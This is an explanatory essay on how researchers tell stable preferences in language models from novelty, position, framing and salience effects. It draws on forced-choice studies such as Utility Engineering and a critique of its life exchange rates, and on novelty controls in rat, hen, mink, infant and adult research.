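# Stable preference or novelty effect: what a language model's repeated choices show about its values

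## What a repeated choice can and cannot show

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece and drawing one. Developers train it on a vast body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. That training may lead it to regularly favour some tasks, topics or outcomes over others. Researchers look for such leanings mostly by offering a model the same two options many times and counting its picks. "Preference" in this work usually means only a regularity in choice and does not imply feeling. A model can also pick one option more often for other reasons, such as the option being new, vivid or listed first.

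Suppose a researcher offers a model two tasks: (A) design a deep-sea creature, or (B) summarise a report. The model must answer with one of the two letters, which is called a forced choice. The researcher sends the same prompt in a hundred fresh conversations, and the model picks the creature in ninety of them.

The example is invented but realistic. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. The system card, a document released with the model, lists designing a "whimsical" deep-ocean creature with "unique adaptations" among the highest-rated tasks. Requests to summarise a report rarely contain such lively words.

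An apparent preference is a choice rate that departs from chance in one particular test, such as ninety picks out of a hundred, whatever the cause. A stable preference is a tendency to choose an option for its content that persists across changes in order, wording, familiarity and occasion.

### Rival explanations

At least six explanations fit the ninety picks equally well. They come apart only when the researcher changes the test.

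| Explanation | What produces the 90 picks | Change to the test | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preference | The content of the task | Any of the changes below | Stays near 90 |
| Novelty effect | The creature is new, rare or surprising, or the prompt calls it new | Show the model several creature tasks before the choice | Falls as the creature becomes familiar |
| Salience | The creature stands out beside a plain request | Make the other task as vivid: summarise the report on a shipwreck | Falls towards 50 |
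| Framing effect | "Design" sounds better than "summarise" | Describe the same two tasks in other words | Moves with the words |
| Position effect | The creature comes first | Put it second and let it keep the letter A | Falls, to about 10 if position does all the work |
| Habit of answering "A" | The creature carries the letter A | Keep it first and give it the letter B | Falls, to about 10 if the letter does all the work |

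Most tests confound an option's position with its letter, because option A is nearly always listed first. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) separates the two for 30 models choosing between short-term and long-term options, first by reversing the order and then by replacing the letters a and b with x and y. It treats a choice that flips under either change as a response to surface form rather than a preference.

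That is a little too strict. A small position bias can flip a model's choice between two options it ranks almost equally without changing its choice when it strongly prefers one. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered twelve models a choice between two identical investment portfolios. An unbiased model would split its answers evenly, but Claude 4.5 Haiku put about 96% of its answers on one label. When one portfolio was clearly better, however, every model favoured it once Buchanan and Foster had corrected for position. So a habit of answering "A" could produce all ninety picks only if the model is close to indifferent between the creature and the report.

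Wording can also change which option a model chooses. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem in two logically equivalent versions. Option B received 4.3% of the answers in one version and 68.8% in the other. The effect of salience is harder to pin down because an option can stand out in so many ways, but *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example. When offered a list of prizes, the models, unlike people, settled on "win nothing", the only entry without a reward. It would be unreasonable to infer from this that the models prefer to win nothing.

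What if the count survives every change in the table? Then there is good reason to speak of a stable preference, though it may still be unclear what the preference is for. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had five models choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and invented cities, with every pair in both orders and under fifty paraphrases of the question. Larger numbers won 70 to 79% of their comparisons. Names that begin with a vowel won 60 to 76% of theirs. Averaged over so many wordings, these are real regularities, and they concern features that a person picking a name might never consider. (Some of them also grew or shrank from one paraphrase to the next, often for no visible reason.)

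The same doubt applies to the model's choice of the creature task. The model may favour invention, oceans or short answers, or it may avoid the summary task because nobody attached a report. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI Revealed Preferences* that a feature that merely accompanies a task's label may drive the choices in their own results. Reordering and rewording the same tasks cannot settle which feature matters. That requires many different creature tasks and many different summaries.

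### Four senses of novelty

"New" is the least precise term in the table. Smedegaard (2022), in *Novelty Knows No Boundaries*, collected six named kinds of novelty from three neuroscience papers and found that the papers defined none of them consistently. The most useful distinction here comes from Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), who argue in *Novelty or Surprise?* that an item is novel when nothing in memory matches it and surprising when it violates an expectation. A locked car door is familiar, but it surprises a driver who has just pressed the unlock button. *Novelty is not surprise* makes much the same distinction for human decision-making. It defines surprise relative to what a person's model of the world predicts, and novelty only by how infrequently the person has encountered something.

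The division must be finer for language models, because an option can be familiar from the training text or from the context (the text a model has in front of it when it answers).

An option can be new in the sense that it has not appeared earlier in the context. This resembles what the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, whose distinctions Barto and colleagues revive, called short-term novelty, meaning that something has not been encountered in the last few minutes. Researchers can remove this novelty by mentioning the option earlier in the conversation, but the effect varies between models. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure* (2026) compared repeated statements with unseen ones and found that repetition raised Qwen2.5-7B's truth ratings by about one point but did not change GPT-5-nano's.

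An option can also be novel because it is rare in training text. A conversation can't change this kind of novelty, which doesn't necessarily make an option more likely to be chosen. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Most gave higher scores to more common words, even after a correction for the fact that pleasant words are common. If language models inherit that preference, they will be less likely to choose a rare option. Rarity is also hard to measure, because overall frequency and current popularity can have different effects. Blumer and colleagues found that a name's overall frequency in the US census made almost no difference to its chances of being chosen, while names popular among babies born in 2020 beat less popular ones 65 to 75% of the time. An option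 may also combine common parts in an uncommon way, which Berlyne called relative novelty. For example, many books mention fish, darkness and high pressure, but a particular whimsical creature that combines them may appear in none.

Surprise is another kind of novelty. A report that a fish had been found living without oxygen would be surprising because it contradicts what the training text leads a model to expect, even though every word in the headline could be ordinary. Surprise also depends on context. A request for a sea creature is less expected halfway through a tax return than in a biology lesson. Surprise is easier to measure in language models than in people because models compute a probability for each next piece of text, and a researcher with access to those probabilities can work out how unexpected an option was.

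Last, a prompt may call the option "new", "latest" or "just discovered" even if it isn't new in any other sense. Smedegaard quotes a well-known definition of an innovation, from the study of how inventions spread, as anything people perceive as new. A label may be enough to create that perception. A model that picks the "new" option may be responding to the word itself, which often appears beside praise in advertising. This is a framing effect as well as a novelty effect, and researchers can test for it by moving the label from one option to the other.

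### Why fresh conversations do not test habituation

According to Smedegaard, people explore or avoid a new stimulus, and these responses weaken as repetition makes it familiar. Psychologists call this weakening habituation. Robotics researchers who worry that volunteers are merely excited by a new robot can therefore let them interact with it briefly before collecting data.

If one person chose the deep-sea creature on ninety of a hundred mornings, that would be decent evidence against a novelty effect, because the creature would no longer be new to them by the hundredth morning.

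A model does not become familiar with an option over a hundred fresh conversations. Anthropic's developer documentation describes its programming interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation history with each request, and the model has no access to anything left out. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, also stay the same from one conversation to the next. Each of the hundred offers is therefore a first encounter. A novelty effect can be as strong in the last conversation as in the first, so the persistence of the ninety picks is not evidence against one.

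An option can still become familiar to a model when earlier encounters with it are part of the context. This can happen when a product's memory feature carries text from one conversation to another, or when a researcher repeats the option inside one long conversation. But many preference studies deliberately prevent this. Buchanan and Foster, for instance, ran every query in an isolated session so that one question could not influence the next. This is good practice for measuring a choice rate, but it makes habituation impossible to observe.

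Repeating the conversation a hundred times reduces sampling noise. For a choice rate p measured over n draws, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which here is 0.03, so the true rate for this exact prompt is probably between 84 and 96%. Ten thousand conversations would narrow the range to between 89.4 and 90.6%, but they would not remove any constant bias. If the creature is listed first in every conversation, for example, running more of them won't correct for any advantage that position gives it.

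*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that repeated answers in fresh contexts are draws from a single model's distribution, so treating them like answers from separate human participants inflates the sample size and makes the results look too precise. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to count independent units instead, such as distinct prompt conditions. By that standard, the sea-creature experiment has a sample size of one. Blumer and colleagues made 20,000 comparisons for each model and type of item, but based their significance tests on the 200 distinct pairs.

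### The simplest random utility model

Why ninety, and not a hundred? If the model leans towards the creature, why does it ever choose the report? The usual answer is a random utility model. Each option has a fixed score u, some random noise is added to each score, and the option with the higher total wins. With one standard choice of noise, the chance of choosing option i over option j is

Pr(choose i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j)))

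If the report has a score of 0 and the creature a score of 2.2, then exp(−2.2) is about 0.11, and the probability of choosing the creature is 1/1.11, or 90%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 7.2 would give the same probabilities as 0 and 2.2. Many studies report the gap on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings. A gap of about 382 Elo points corresponds to a 90% choice rate, and a gap of 600 points corresponds to 97%.

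The noise is an assumption when the choices are made by people, but Buchanan and Foster show that it describes language models exactly, at least where the model's first piece of output is its answer. The model computes a score for every piece of text that could come next and turns the scores into probabilities by a rule of this form. The size of the noise depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Dividing the gap by the temperature gives the effective gap, so the 90% measured at temperature 1 would become about 99% at temperature 0.5 and 75% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the higher-scoring option every time, however slight its lead, so a result of 100 out of 100 at temperature zero doesn't show how strong the leaning is. The description is less exact for models that write out their reasoning before they answer,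 because randomness then enters at every step.

Economists call the score a utility, but the formula does not tie it to the option's content. A gap of 2.2 could come entirely from content, or half from content and half from the option being listed first. We cannot tell which from a single experiment that presents the options in only one order.

Finding that a model's scores are consistent doesn't help on its own either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted scores to the choices of seven models in four subject areas and predicted choices left out of the fitting with 94.4% accuracy on average. That is strong evidence that the choices follow one ranking. But the choices of a model that always picked the more vividly worded option would also follow one ranking, from least to most vivid. A fitted scale would predict those choices very well, but it would measure only vividness.

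### Stated and revealed preference

Wang and colleagues call a preference stated when a model says what it would prefer without facing the consequences, and revealed when it has to act on its choice. In their experiments, the model picks a task and then has to start work on it. The sea-creature test as described yields only a stated preference, since the conversation ends when the model answers with a letter. It would test revealed preference if the researcher then required the model to design the creature.

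Stated preferences can be measured without a forced choice. *Value Leakage* (2026) asks models to rate activities from 0 to 100, in several wordings. Researchers also use the terms differently. Buchanan and Foster use "revealed preference" for one-letter answers about imaginary portfolios. Wang and colleagues would not accept this, since they rejected the same label for an earlier study built on hypothetical cases. The stricter usage seems preferable because it separates stated from revealed preferences, which often differ in people. But it does not remove the rival explanations, because a model that answers "A" out of habit will still go on to do task A.

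### Why the difference matters

One reason to care why a model repeats a choice is to predict what it will do elsewhere. If the ninety picks express a stable preference, an agent free to arrange its own work might keep choosing to invent creatures. If they come from newness in the context, the model should choose this less often once it has invented a few creatures. If they come from the letter A, they don't help predict what the model will do when tasks have no letters. Even in better tests, measured preferences are an unreliable guide to behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to preference questions to predict their play in the final round of several games, where they had no later move to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong on the models' own monetary payoff. *Value Leakage* gives some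 evidence that preferences do affect behaviour, since how long models persisted in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it.

Developers also need to know what their training has instilled. Buchanan and Foster trained one model towards chosen levels of caution about financial risk, and its later choices closely matched those targets. To check such training or find unintended leanings, a developer needs a measurement that does not change with the order of the options.

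A model's choices may also be relevant to model welfare, the question of whether an AI system's interests could matter morally. Anthropic ran its task comparisons partly because satisfying or frustrating a model's genuine preferences, if it has any, may be relevant to its welfare, but it was not confident that such results provide meaningful insight into this. Even if some models do have interests, a developer who assigned a model more tasks about sea creatures because of ninety answers might be responding to its habit of answering "A" rather than to a preference.

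## How researchers separate novelty from preference in animals and people

Rats and infants cannot say why they chose something, so researchers had to find other ways to tell liking from curiosity long before anyone studied the choices of language models. Their main method is to control which option is new.

### Rats and unfamiliar objects

Cyrenne and Brown (2011), in *Effects of suppressing gonadal hormones on response to novel objects*, gave 48 adolescent rats a choice between a familiar object and a new one. Each rat spent ten minutes getting used to an empty chamber, then five minutes with two objects, such as a toy watering can and a jar of rocks. After a two-minute break, the researchers replaced one object with a new one and gave the rat another five minutes. The rats spent about 68.5% of their object time with the new one. Researchers often report this result as the time with the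 new object minus the time with the familiar one, divided by the total, which here is 0.37. A score of 0 would mean no preference.

Cyrenne and Brown used counterbalancing in case the rats just liked the watering can, varying which object was new, and which side it was on, from rat to rat. A pilot study had also shown that rats found all the objects about equally interesting. The 68.5% is therefore a novelty effect, and time spent with an option does not by itself show liking.

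The same design can also measure liking. Suppose rats spent 80% of their time with the can when it was new and 40% when it was familiar. The 40-point gap would come from newness, and the 60% average would show that the rats also somewhat liked the can itself.

The novelty effect was strong in untreated males, weaker in males given a drug that suppresses sex hormones, and too weak in the twelve untreated females to distinguish from chance. Researchers therefore can't measure the effect in one group and subtract it from the results of another.

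Researchers can instead show the same objects repeatedly until interest in them levels off. Olarte-Sánchez, Amin and colleagues (2015), in *Perirhinal cortex lesions impair tests of object recognition memory*, showed rats the same pair of objects four times in a row, for up to a minute each time, and then introduced a new pair. The rats explored each pair less as it became familiar, and exploration rose sharply when the next pair arrived. Without that rise, the decline could have meant that the rats were tired or bored with the whole maze.

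Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues also found that a forced choice can miss a response to novelty. They compared 12 healthy rats with 16 in which they had damaged a brain region involved in recognising objects. An hour after first encountering an object, the damaged rats did not reliably favour a new object placed beside it. But when a trial contained either two new objects or two familiar ones, they explored the new pairs for longer, much as the healthy rats did. They could apparently tell that something was new without identifying which object it was.

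Animals can also avoid things because they are new. *Hippocampal Acetylcholine Depletion Has No Effect on Anxiety, Spatial Novelty Preference* (McHugh, Francis and colleagues, 2015) describes one test in which rats normally favour a maze arm they have not yet explored. The researchers counterbalanced which arm was "familiar" and which was "novel". In another test, they timed how long the same rats, now hungry, hesitated before eating in unfamiliar places, sometimes with unfamiliar food. According to Smedegaard, researchers have mostly treated attraction or aversion to novelty as an inborn trait of a species, though some now argue that it depends on context. Researchers who correct for novelty may therefore have to adjust for either attraction or aversion.

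Position can also distort the results of animal studies. Soga, Shiramatsu and Takahashi (2018), in *Preference test of sound among multiple alternatives in rats*, let 41 rats roam an arena in which the sound depended on where the rat was. They reshuffled the sounds every 20 seconds so that no sound would benefit from a favourite corner. But the rats stayed put in about 70% of these periods, so the time they spent with a sound depended heavily on where they were when it came on.

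Soga and colleagues therefore built a second measure from the rats' movements. It takes the share of periods in which a rat that started elsewhere ended at a given sound, and subtracts the share in which a rat that started at the sound ended elsewhere. One rat moved to silence in 7 of the 18 periods it started elsewhere and left silence in 1 of the 7 it started there, so its score for silence was 7/18 − 1/7, or about 0.25. To check the measure, the researchers created a preference for one tone in ten rats by pairing it with rewarding brain stimulation. The movement score for that tone had risen by the third day, but time spent showed no significant change, so measuring time alone would have missed the preference.

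### Making animals work for access

In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, the animal welfare biologist Marian Dawkins (1977) offered hens a choice between a battery cage and an outdoor run. Hens that had been living outside strongly preferred the run. Dawkins reports that caged hens preferred it too, but only after they had got used to it. Novelty had hidden their preference at first, so a single test on the first day could have given the wrong answer. The hens showed no preference between the cage and a larger indoor pen, perhaps because the two seemed too similar to them.

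A free choice shows which option an animal favours but not how strongly. Dawkins went on to pit the run against food and company. Later, in *From an animal's point of view* (1990), Dawkins proposed treating the price an animal will pay to reach or escape a situation as an index of how it feels about it. One needn't accept the part about feelings to find the price useful. Economists describe the response to price by its elasticity:

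elasticity = percentage fall in consumption / percentage rise in price

If a 10% rise in price cuts an animal's consumption by 5%, the elasticity is 0.5 and demand is inelastic, meaning the animal largely keeps up its consumption as the price rises. If consumption falls by 20%, the elasticity is 2.

Olsson and Keeling (2002), in *The push-door for measuring motivation in hens*, used a weighted door to measure how hard hens would work to reach a perch. They first found the heaviest door each of seven hens would push to reach food when hungry. At nightfall, they offered the hens a perch behind a door set at 25, 50, 75 and finally 100% of that maximum. The median hen pushed up to 75% for the perch. For a sham perch of similar shape, covered by a board to prevent roosting, the median was zero, and only one hen pushed at all.

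Novelty is unlikely to explain this result. The hens had grown up with perches, and Olsson and Keeling analysed only the second of two runs through the whole series of weights. The sham perch also controlled for any wish to get through the door or inspect what was behind it. The sample of seven hens was small, but the difference was large.

Making animals work for a resource does not by itself rule out novelty, because animals will also work for new things. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, gave sixteen mink access to seven compartments through weighted doors. One held a pool, one held toys such as tennis balls, and one held objects such as traffic cones, which the researchers changed every day. Another was left empty to measure the value of extra space alone. The mink valued the pool most. Locking them out of it for a day raised a stress hormone in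 their urine by 34%, compared with 50% when they went without food.

With doors of up to 1.25 kg, though, the heaviest door each mink opened did not clearly separate the pool from the changing objects, because most of the animals could still open the heaviest doors. A second experiment, with sixteen other mink, raised the limit to 3 kg. On average, the heaviest door they opened was about 2.1 kg for food, 2.0 kg for the pool, 1.6 kg for the changing objects and 1.3 kg for the toys. The mink would apparently do some work for novelty, as long as someone kept changing the objects. Working hard to reach something therefore shows that an animal wants it now, but not that the animal would still want it once it was familiar.

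The results also depend on the measure. When the doors became heavier, mink made fewer visits but stayed longer, so counting visits exaggerated the drop in their use of the resources. Recording the heaviest door a mink opens avoids this problem, and this measure may also be less sensitive to salience. *Is out of sight out of mind?* tested six mink when they could and could not see and smell the resources at the point of choice. These cues altered four of the five measures of motivation, but not the heaviest door opened.

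How hard an animal will work for something may also depend less on past experience than its free choices do. In one push-door test, 28 hens pushed similar weights to dustbathe in peat whether they had grown up with peat or never had any. Each of the four groups had few hens, so this result is only suggestive.

The order of testing is harder to control when equipment is scarce. In *Cows are highly motivated to access a grooming substrate*, the researchers had one weighted gate for ten cows and had to work around the routine of a working dairy farm. They could not balance the order of the tests, so they tested the mechanical brush first and again last, with fresh feed and an empty space in between. A large difference between the two brush tests would have revealed an effect of order or growing familiarity. Before testing, the cows had five days to get used to the pen and the brush.

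### When infants look longer

With infants, researchers measure where they look. In a 1964 experiment, Robert Fantz showed infants ten pairs of magazine pictures, each pair for a minute. One picture was the same in every pair, and the other was always new. Infants older than about two months looked less and less at the repeated picture relative to the new ones.

In other studies, infants looked longer at what they already knew. Hunter and Ames proposed in 1988 that infants look longer at a familiar picture while they still have more to learn from it. Once they have fully taken it in, a new picture offers more to learn, so they look longer at the new one. This shift should come later for younger infants and for more complex pictures.

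If this is right, the same infant may look longer at the familiar picture after a few seconds of exposure and at the new one after a minute, without liking either picture more. A researcher who tests near the point where the infant switches may find no preference. But the account is too flexible, because a researcher can always attribute longer looking at the familiar picture to too little exposure and longer looking at the new one to enough exposure.

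The remedy is to fix the predictions before collecting any data. *ManyBabies 5*, a large collaboration of infant researchers, set out to do this for experiments that vary age, familiarity and complexity. The evidence so far is stronger for the account's prediction about long exposure than for its prediction about short exposure. *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults* reports that participants looked longer at new stimuli after long exposure, but did not prefer familiar ones after short exposure. A model in which people look where they expect to learn most fitted the paper's data better than one based on surprise.

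### Familiarity, pricing and past choices in adults

In adults, familiarity often increases liking. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed invented words to people, between zero and 25 times each, and told them the words were Turkish adjectives. He then asked them to guess how good or bad the meaning of each word was. They guessed better meanings for the words they had seen more often. Different people saw different words most often, so the result did not depend on some words sounding nicer. Zajonc called this the mere-exposure effect.

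The finding that repeated exposure increases liking has held up well. Robert Bornstein's 1989 review of 208 experiments found a modest average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. A 2017 review by Matthew Montoya and colleagues found that liking rises with repetition at first and later falls.

A researcher who shows people one option repeatedly to remove its novelty may also make them like it more. It is safer to familiarise people with both options equally, or to counterbalance which one each person sees beforehand.

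Changing the question can also reverse a preference, even when the options stay the same. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with almost equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants (73%) did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

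One common explanation is that people focus more on the amounts of money when naming a price and more on the odds when choosing. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but replicated it with real money at stake. Counterbalancing would not remove these reversals. A ranking based on choices may differ from one based on prices or ratings, so a researcher needs to check both before calling either a stable preference.

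Choosing an option might itself change how much a person likes it. In the traditional experiment, people rate some objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them again. The chosen object's rating usually goes up and the rejected one's goes down. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) point out in *Does choice change preferences?* that this design can produce such a change even when preferences are stable. Suppose someone rates two paintings 6 out of 10, but on average would give the first 6.5 and the second 5.5. They will probably choose the first. Their next ratings are also likely to be nearer 6.5 and 5.5, whether or not they made a choice in between.

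Alós-Ferrer and Granic avoided the problem by deciding in advance what people would choose. They paired a target lottery, such as a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50, with another that was plainly better or worse. Nearly everyone took the better one, so chance determined whether a participant chose or rejected the target. Participants then chose between the target and a third lottery that was neither plainly better nor worse. They did this for eight targets, and one of their choices decided what they were paid.

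Participants who had earlier chosen the target lotteries picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average. Those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times, and a separate group who had never seen them picked them 6.06 times. The results showed no sign that choosing a lottery, or merely being exposed to it, made people like it more. However, placing a lottery on the right of the screen raised its chance of being picked by nearly four percentage points.

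This is good evidence that any effect in lotteries is small. Alós-Ferrer and Granic registered their plan beforehand and calculated that they needed 650 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is below the average of 0.26 reported in earlier work on choice and preference. They had 586 after excluding people who had picked a plainly worse lottery, but including those people did not change the result. The result is weaker evidence about faces or holidays, where people have no stated odds and amounts to go by. The study is also a weak test of mere exposure, because participants had seen each target only once, while Zajonc's had seen some words 25 times.

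### Which controls carry over to a language model

Counterbalanced familiarisation works better on a model than on a rat. Researchers can't undo a rat's exposure to the watering can, so Cyrenne and Brown had to compare different rats. With a model, a researcher can give otherwise identical copies different conversations, one in which the sea-creature task is already familiar and one in which the report is. The exposure has to be in the context. Resetting the model also solves the dairy farm's problem, because the model can start each test without any memory of earlier ones.

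Researchers can check language models for preference reversals in almost the same way, by asking for a choice in one conversation and a rating in another so that the first answer doesn't influence the second. A model trained towards a known level of financial caution, like Buchanan and Foster's, could serve the same purpose as the rats' rewarded tone, by showing whether a new test detects a known preference.

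Past experience is much harder to control in language models than in animals. Cyrenne and Brown bred their own rats, and Dawkins knew which hens had lived outdoors. Researchers outside the company that trained a model rarely know what its training data contained, so they can't safely assume that an option is new to it. Inventing an object helps, but the words that describe it will still be familiar to the model.

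Looking time has no good equivalent in language models, because a model receives the whole prompt and does not divide its time between the options. The length of its answer is a poor substitute, since some tasks need more words. Tests that make an animal work for what it wants are also hard to adapt. Olsson and Keeling could compare how hard hens pushed for a perch and for food because they knew that a hungry hen wants food and that a heavy door is hard to open. With a model, a researcher would first have to show that the model tends to avoid whatever is used in place of the heavy door.

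## Forced-choice studies that fit a single scale of value

Researchers can estimate how strongly a language model favours an option from how often the model chooses it. If they compare each option with many others, they can combine thousands of A-or-B answers into one scale of value. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models and concluded that coherent "value systems" had emerged in the larger ones.

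### From A-or-B answers to a scale

The study used 500 short descriptions of things that might happen. Some were about the model itself ("You receive a kayak"), and others were about the world, such as an asteroid striking Earth or the discovery of a new species in the Amazon. The model was shown two of these as observations about the state of the world, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and was told to answer only "A" or "B".

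Mazeika and colleagues usually sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a model picks the kayak ten times out of ten when it comes first and six times out of ten when it comes second, its choice rate for the kayak is 80%. A model that always answers "A" has a choice rate of 50% for each option.

Testing all 124,750 pairs of the 500 outcomes would take a lot of compute, so the researchers began with a random selection of pairs and fitted a first scale. They then repeatedly added pairs that the scale placed close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far. Pairs that are far apart on the scale, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike, add very little information because the model's choice is easy to predict.

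The scale itself is a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published the idea in 1927. It is a random utility model like the one described earlier, except that the noise follows a bell curve and can be larger for some outcomes than for others. Each outcome x has an average score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and

Pr(choose x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

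The function Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

Suppose the deep-sea creature has an average score of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the report has an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The combined noise is √(0.36 + 0.25), or 0.78. The gap of 1.0 between the averages is 1.28 times this noise, so the predicted choice rate is Φ(1.28), or 90%, which matches the ninety picks out of a hundred. If the creature's standard deviation were 1.5, the same gap would produce a choice rate of only 74%. A rate near 50% can therefore mean that two outcomes have similar averages or that the score of at least one of them varies a lot. Comparisons with other outcomes help distinguish these two explanations.

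The researchers find the averages and standard deviations that best reproduce the observed choices, then check them against choices left out of the fitting. The fit improved as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a flat in New York, and the flat to a kayak. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed cycles, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss settled each pair.

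So the answers are far from arbitrary. Simple statistical readouts of a model's internal activity could also predict the scores, and did so better in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. These results don't establish whether the scores predict how a model acts.

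### Why novelty can also produce a consistent ranking

A cycle count can rule out random answers, but it cannot rule out a novelty effect. Suppose a model has a constant liking for rare or surprising outcomes, so that its score for outcome x is

u(x) = v(x) + b × n(x)

Here v(x) is the value of the content, n(x) is how new or surprising the outcome is, and b is the strength of the preference for novelty. Each outcome still has one total score, so preferences that follow these scores cannot form a cycle.

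| Outcome | Content, v | Surprise, n | Total if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You receive a horse | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| You receive a kayak | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| A new species is discovered | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The invented numbers in the table move the new species from last place to first without creating any inconsistency.

Mazeika and colleagues sampled the answers independently, so each outcome was equally new every time. If n had changed while they were collecting answers, for example because some outcomes had become familiar in a long conversation, cycles might have appeared. They also found similar scores across seven languages and several wordings and labels, a kind of test the next section discusses. None of these changes makes an outcome less surprising, because the discovery of a species is as surprising in Korean as in English. Scores also barely changed when long software engineering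 logs came before the question, but those logs had nothing to do with the outcomes and so could not make them familiar.

Two other results also don't settle whether the choices reflect stable preferences or a novelty effect. Larger models came closer to scoring a gamble at the average of its prizes' scores, as the standard theory of rational choice requires. A model that gave surprising prizes a bonus could pass this test too, as long as it averaged the bonus along with everything else. Larger models also had more similar scales to one another, probably because their training data overlap. But models trained on the same text should also have similar expectations about what is rare, so a novelty effect could make their scales similar too.

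A test of means and ends is better evidence that content matters. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. In larger models, the score of a starting situation increasingly reflected the endings it was likely to lead to. This pattern largely disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic odds, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. A liking for rarity alone would not produce this difference. Rarity could still add something to the scores, however, and both hard work and promotions may simply appear in approving sentences.

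### Exchange rates and the value of news

The study's most startling results were exchange rates between human lives. The researchers asked models to compare different numbers of people from different groups, and fitted a curve for each group X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

N is the number of people, and a_X and b_X are constants. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of the numbers of people at which their curves give the same score. If both groups have the same slope a, the rate is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. With a slope of 0.5, a difference of 1.15 makes ten people in one group count for as much as one in the other. Halving that difference reduces the rate to about three to one, so modest changes in the scores can greatly change the exchange rate.

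Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life and roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They called such results "morally concerning".

One reader of the paper reran these experiments with the released code. With the original wording, GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued one atheist life as much as 5.9 Christian lives. The reader then reworded the options to state who would die as well as who would be saved. For example, an option that had only mentioned saving 600 Christians now added that 500 Muslims would die, and the other option stated the reverse. With the new wording, the rate between Christian and atheist lives fell to 1.4, and the rate between American and Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7. The order of the groups stayed the same, but the gaps between them shrank by roughly 70 to 80% on the logarithmic scale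 of the fitted curves.

If the original question had really been about whom to save, the additions would have changed nothing. The reader suggested that models were instead rating how welcome each item would be as news. People recover from serious illnesses every day, so news of one more recovery hardly changes anyone's view of the world, while an unexpected gift of $30 changes it at least a little.

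A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an outcome is worth v if it happens, and the model already gives it a probability p. Before the news, its expected value is pv. Afterwards it is v, so the news is worth

v − pv = (1 − p)v

If saving a life is worth 100 but was already 99% certain, the news that it will happen is worth 1. If receiving $30 is worth 3 and had a 1% chance of happening, the news is worth 2.97. A model that ranked outcomes by the value of this news would pick the money despite valuing the life more than thirty times as highly. Its ranking would also be transitive, because each outcome has a single news value of (1 − p)v, where p is its prior probability and v is its worth to the model.

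This differs slightly from a constant liking for novelty. Surprise would make good news better and bad news worse, whereas a novelty bonus would make any unexpected outcome more attractive, including a bad one such as an asteroid strike.

News can also change what a person believes about other things. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so news that a Nigerian patient has recovered from it is good. News that an American patient has recovered is more worrying, because it may mean that malaria has begun to spread in the United States. Someone could prefer the first news without thinking that an American life is worth less.

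The paper's first author replied that the prompt's design was intentional. It asked models to compare two states of the world with an assumed baseline, and did not say that choosing one outcome would prevent the other. The author argued that adding this condition would change the states being compared, so the scores need not match. The author accepted that the paper should have been clearer about this, but thought the malaria example did not apply because people die of terminal illnesses everywhere. The reader answered that malaria was only an extreme case of a general problem.

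The reply explains why the two wordings could give different rates, but it also makes the original rates less alarming, because preferring one piece of news to another is not the same as being willing to let ten people die to save one. But the reader's experiment does not show that surprise caused the original gap, because the new wording also mentioned deaths, which may have changed the answers for other reasons. To measure the effect of surprise, an experiment would have to vary how expected each rescue was while keeping the stakes the same.

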